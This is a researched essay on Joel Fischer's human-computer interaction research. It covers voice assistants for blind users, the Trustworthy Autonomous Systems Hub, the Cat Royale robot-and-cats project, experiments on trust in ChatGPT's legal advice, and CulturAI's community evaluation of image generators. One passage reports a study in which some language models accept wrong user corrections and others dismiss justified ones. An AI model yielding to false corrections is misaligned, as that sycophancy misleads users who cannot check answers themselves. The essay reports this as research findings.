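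A 2026 paper, *"I'M BLIND, ChatGPT"*, seems from its title to concern breakdown and repair (the work of putting a misunderstanding right) when visually impaired people talk to ChatGPT. This is very close to Fischer's earlier research, but there is no good basis for crediting him with the paper. Responsible AI UK, the national programme in which he now leads research, lists it without authors on its *PROBabLE Futures* page. The paper's "RAi UK Leadership" tag is weak evidence of his involvement, because papers on prostate surgery carry the same tag. Fischer's confirmed work on language models includes experiments on legal advice, which are a separate line of research.

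The design advice to keep responses short looks better supported now than it did in 2019. In *Speaking with LLMs*, Leporini (2026) found that blind and visually impaired users still have difficulty controlling long spoken answers. Listeners can't skim these answers the way sighted users skim text on a screen, so they have to wait for the part they need.

Some experimental evidence also supports telling people what went wrong. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with a chat assistant. They trusted it more when it acknowledged its mistakes, and early acknowledgement tended to work better. This experiment measured trust, whereas Fischer and colleagues were interested in whether people could get the task done.

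Progressivity needs more care with language models than it did with the Echo. When the Echo failed, everybody at the table could hear it. A language model nearly always produces an answer, so the conversation can continue smoothly even when the answer is wrong. Users' corrections aren't a dependable safeguard. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß challenged several models' answers to maths questions, some of which had no solution. Some models kept their answers after nearly every correction, including justified ones, while others readily accepted wrong corrections.

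This matters most to people who can't check the answer themselves. In a two-week diary study by Rudaz and colleagues, 20 blind and low-vision people used an AI application to describe their surroundings. They were generally satisfied with it, although some of its descriptions were wrong. As their trust grew, they began using it for more serious tasks, including reading their medical records.

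## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub and Responsible AI UK, from 2020

From 2020, Fischer helped to run national research programmes alongside his own research. The first was the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of Britain's public research money.

### The Hub and Fischer's post

UKRI put £33 million into a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, including £12 million for the Hub, according to *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a launch announcement from Horizon, a Nottingham research institute. Southampton led the Hub in partnership with Nottingham and King's College London. Over 60 outside organisations joined them, including BAE Systems, the BBC and Microsoft Research. UKRI also funded separate projects called research nodes, each working on one problem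 such as security or resilience. Horizon expected seven nodes, while the University of Southampton counts six.

Ramchurn directed the Hub, and Derek McAuley, then Horizon's director, led the Nottingham team at its launch. No source gives a date for Fischer's appointment as research director. In *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2020, Sean Riley introduced him only as an associate professor. The years 2020 to 2024 are the Hub's own dates, so he may have taken the post after 2020. His exact duties are unclear. Ramchurn told Riley that the Hub would start new projects to fill gaps between the nodes as problems came up, and a research director would presumably have overseen those projects.

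Fischer also presented the Hub's research to others, for example in an undated online talk, the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*. He said the Hub defined an autonomous system as software, machines and people that together can act with little or no human supervision. Horizon's announcement had defined such systems as technologies only. Because the Hub's definition includes people, it covers an exam board that lets an algorithm set grades as well as a self-driving car. It also fits Fischer's 2016 argument that designers should consider the people around a machine. But the definition excludes very little, and researchers who study driverless cars may have few problems in common with those who study exam grades.

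### What Fischer has said about autonomous systems

In the Edinburgh talk, Fischer listed harms from systems that had gone wrong, including lowered A-level results, hate speech, wrongful convictions and fatal accidents. He argued that computer scientists and engineers need social scientists, humanities scholars and lawyers to deal with them. The A-level case supports him. In 2020 England's exam regulator replaced cancelled school-leaving exams with grades from an algorithm, then withdrew those grades after protests. The algorithm kept national results close to those of earlier years, as its designers intended, so better engineering alone wouldn't have settled people's objection that it was unfair to individual students.

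On the podcast, he complained that the press lumps very different systems together as autonomous, when the most advanced ones in use were autopilots that worked only under certain conditions. He approved of Tesla's requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and described the balance between machine and human control as central to the Hub's work. His account of driving is now out of date, because driverless taxis carry passengers.

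Fischer also called the Nest, a thermostat that learns what temperature people want, a failure because in his view it takes no account of how people who live together agree on a temperature. He said his partner turns the heating up at home when he is already comfortable. Christine Evers, a computer scientist on the same panel, saw this as a problem of prediction under uncertainty, which researchers were already working on. The disagreement affects how to design the thermostat, because a better model of the household would fix it if Evers is right. On Fischer's view, the household would still have to decide whose preference to follow, even if the thermostat predicted everyone's perfectly.

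When Riley asked what "trustworthy by design" means, Fischer replied that it depends on the application, the domain and the technology. Ramchurn hoped that within four years there would be some way of certifying autonomous systems. A certificate that covers only the product is hard to reconcile with Fischer's answer, as Ramchurn recognised. A certificate for one product in one stated use would fit that answer better.

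Fischer blamed social media filter bubbles largely on companies that make money from users' attention. He thought news feeds had been fine when they showed posts in chronological order.

### Cat Royale

In 2022 the Hub engaged Blast Theory, a group of artists based near Brighton, to make a work about trust in robots (Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues, 2025, *Cat Royale*). The artists decided to have a robot play with cats. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team designed and ran the project. The paper, which lists Fischer last of ten authors, won a Best Paper award at CHI in 2024.

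Three cats, a parent and two offspring, spent six hours a day for twelve days in an enclosure with a robot arm at its centre. The arm could reach 76 centimetres and lift half a kilogram. The team chose a small one so that the cats could easily get away from it.

About six minutes after each game ended, software called the decision engine picked a cat and proposed a game for it, such as dragging a feathered toy along the floor. One of the artists accepted or refused. The arm planned its own movements but moved only while an operator held down a button. The artists then scored how eagerly each cat had played, from 0 to 5, and the software used the scores to choose later games. It chose largely at random in the early days, then increasingly favoured games each cat had enjoyed. A welfare officer separately rated each cat's stress every 15 minutes.

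The robot offered more than 500 games. The artists refused 226 proposals, about three in ten. Some repeated a recent game, some risked making the arm fail, and others would have given a cat too many treats.

The operator had to step in as well. On the third day a feather boa caught on a pipe, so the operator released the button and moved the arm's joints one at a time to free it. On the tenth day a cat named Clover discovered that pulling a toy from a certain angle made one of the joints give way, and the operator briefly lost control. Clover eventually tore off a toy bird and dragged it away, tipping over the water fountain.

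Schneiders and colleagues concluded that designers have to design the "robot world" around a robot as well as the robot itself. After the feather boa got caught, the team shortened the stick it hung from instead of changing the software. Soft toys drew the cats' attention away from the arm and made collisions gentler. High walkways let the cats watch from out of reach, and racks kept the toys where the arm could find them. The team chose cats that looked different so that the camera software could tell them apart. People with no training in robotics can make changes like these, as owners of robot vacuum cleaners already do when they rearrange their homes.

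Some of this advice depends on how good the robot is. The racks and the choice of cats made up for weaknesses in the arm and the camera software, so a robot with better vision and grip would need less help. But cats need somewhere to retreat however capable the robot is.

Schneiders and colleagues also argued against eventually replacing the people behind the scenes with automation. They suggested that future systems should involve people more, because owners enjoy playing with their pets. This is a good reason to let an owner help direct the games, but a poor reason to make somebody count treats, which software could easily do. The researchers held more firmly that a person must always take responsibility for welfare.

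The project can't show that the robot made the cats happier. The artists scored the play themselves while also trying to make an entertaining film, and play was only an indirect measure of happiness. Nobody compared the robot with a person waving a string. The cats completed all twelve days, and the team didn't have to withdraw any of them for stress or injury. They often waited at the enclosure door. The 2024 paper doesn't cover the public's reaction to the film, so it provides little evidence on whether watching a robot play with cats changes anyone's trust in robots.

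### Legal advice from a lawyer or a language model

In Cat Royale, someone was ready to stop any movement the robot made. People who ask a chatbot for legal advice usually have no such safeguard, so it matters how readily they would act on the advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments that tested this with 288 people living in the UK. Fischer is one of the seven authors, and the team presented the work at CHI in 2025.

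The researchers wrote 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, based on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, as did lawyers who specialised in each area and hadn't seen the model's answers. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants saw a label naming the source. The second repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people.

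| | Mean for ChatGPT | Mean for lawyers | Effect size (Cohen's d<sub>z</sub>) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The preference for ChatGPT was statistically significant in both conditions where the source was hidden (p < .001 and p = .002), but not when participants knew the source (p = .28). The preference was small, at half a point or less on a nine-point scale, and participants rated both sources highly.

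The evidence that a label removes the preference is weak. The test of whether labelling changed the gap between the sources only just reached significance (p = .04). Its Bayes factor was 1.58, which means the data were only about one and a half times as likely if labelling changed the gap as if it didn't.

In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or a language model had written each answer. Based on these ratings, they would have correctly identified the lawyer's answer in a pair with one of each kind 59% of the time. This was clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing (p < .001, d = 0.53), but it would be little help to someone deciding which answer to trust.

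Before this experiment, the researchers deleted openings such as "As a lawyer" from three of ChatGPT's answers. In the first two experiments, these openings may have misled some participants about the source. They appeared in only three of the 18 answers, so they probably don't explain the whole preference.

Style may explain more of it. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The format was also unfamiliar to the lawyers, who rarely advise clients in a single paragraph.

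Schneiders and colleagues discuss the preference as "overtrust", but nobody checked whether the advice was correct. If ChatGPT's answers were as good as the lawyers', preferring them was not a mistake. But in one question, a council had rejected somebody's metal fence, and ChatGPT advised the owner to comply. The lawyer explained that the general planning rules limit a fence's height but not its material or colour, except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a person who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were allowed to build.

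Newer models are far more capable than ChatGPT-4o, so the risk of bad advice may now be smaller. The finding that readers can barely tell who wrote an answer probably still holds.

### Responsible AI UK and Cornerstone

The TAS Hub funded the legal experiments together with Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), the larger programme in which Fischer now works. UKRI announced £31 million for RAi UK in June 2023, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Cambridge academics join consortium to develop trustworthy and secure AI* (2023). Fischer's long-standing colleague Ramchurn is its chief executive, and Rodden, another long-standing colleague, chairs its executive management team, according to RAi UK, which also describes Rodden as Nottingham's incoming pro-vice-chancellor for research.

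Fischer first led the research pillar of Responsible AI UK. His University of Nottingham biography still lists him in that role, but the programme now lists Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineering professor at the Open University, as chair of the research pillar and Fischer as principal investigator of Cornerstone. It gives no date for the change.

Responsible AI UK's *Research overview* describes Cornerstone as a set of projects led by the programme's own postdoctoral researchers. It is meant to complement the large "keystone" projects, in which teams from several universities study AI in health care, law enforcement and finance. Fischer was probably involved before the scheme was called Cornerstone. The programme's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) mentions 15 early-career researchers developing projects for a "Coordinating Keystone" that he was to lead, which sounds like the same scheme.

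### CulturAI

One Cornerstone project, CulturAI, ran from February 2025 to February 2026 and studied how image generators depict different cultures. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), on which Fischer is last author, draws on workshops and evaluations with 59 people from 19 countries.

The team began by reviewing 27 studies and listing what researchers use as stand-ins for culture, such as food, clothing and festivals. They planned to turn the list into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In three online workshops, participants who worked in cultural studies warned them against any universal test. Several people also felt that an image was wrong but could not explain why, a reaction that is difficult to record on a checklist.

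Workshop participants judged the same outputs differently. When they asked Google's Gemini for a "standard breakfast", it almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Most of them objected, but some accepted that a vague request needs a default. They also disagreed about a picture of children using technology in a Congolese village. One participant thought it reflected daily life in rural Africa, while another found the children "very regimented" compared with those in the model's unprompted version. A Rohingya participant had tried almost every image generator he could find but couldn't get a recognisable picture of his own culture.

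The team therefore developed a procedure for members of a culture to carry out themselves:

1. Write a short statement about who you are and your connection to the culture.
2. Agree on the wording of the prompts with the other evaluators.
3. Write down what the images should and shouldn't include.
4. Generate at least three images per model for each prompt.
5. Judge each image against your expectations and record the reasons.
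6. Discuss the results with other evaluators from the same culture.

Writing down expectations first makes it harder for evaluators to invent objections afterwards, although it may lead them to rate an accurate image lower because they hadn't expected it. The discussion can reveal why an image causes harm. Swiss participants, for instance, noted that their government uses the mountains and cheese in the images to attract tourists. Ugandans worried that constant rural scenes, even when users requested a city, would make outsiders think the country had no urban areas.

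The procedure is slow, and developers release new models faster than groups like these can meet. It is also harder to compare models this way than with an automated benchmark. The workshop participants weren't typical users, since 29 of the 34 described themselves as experts and all spoke English. A developer could reasonably use automated tests for routine checks and groups like these to decide what to test for.

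### Regulation and advanced AI

Fischer doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the risks of advanced AI, or on alignment in the sense of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The "(mis-)alignment" in his biography is the cultural kind that CulturAI studied.

The UKRI TAS Hub responded to the British government's plans for AI regulation in *AI Regulation Proposals*. It argued that the planned education for businesses and developers didn't go far enough, and wanted them to learn ethical judgement instead of ticking boxes. It is unconfirmed whether Fischer helped write the response.

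In November 2025 Fischer put his name to a stronger statement, *Response to call for input for EMRTD Study* (Reyez-Cruz, Kiden and colleagues, 2025), written to a United Nations expert body on behalf of CulturAI. He and his colleagues argued that technology companies can't protect cultural rights through self-regulation and that all AI systems need regulation, including consumer tools that seem low-risk. They also called for assessments of whether a system marginalises local knowledge or takes data out of a community's control.

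CulturAI's evidence supports only part of this. It shows that image generators misrepresent some cultures and that members of those cultures expect this to cause harm. The case for regulating every AI system rests on a broader argument that many small harms add up, which the workshops didn't test. Reyez-Cruz and colleagues warned that regulation can shut out smaller companies, and they wanted incentives and practical standards alongside it. Fischer was one of five advisers on the submission, which had nine lead authors. He presumably agrees with its general direction, but his advisory role doesn't show that he supports its specific demands.
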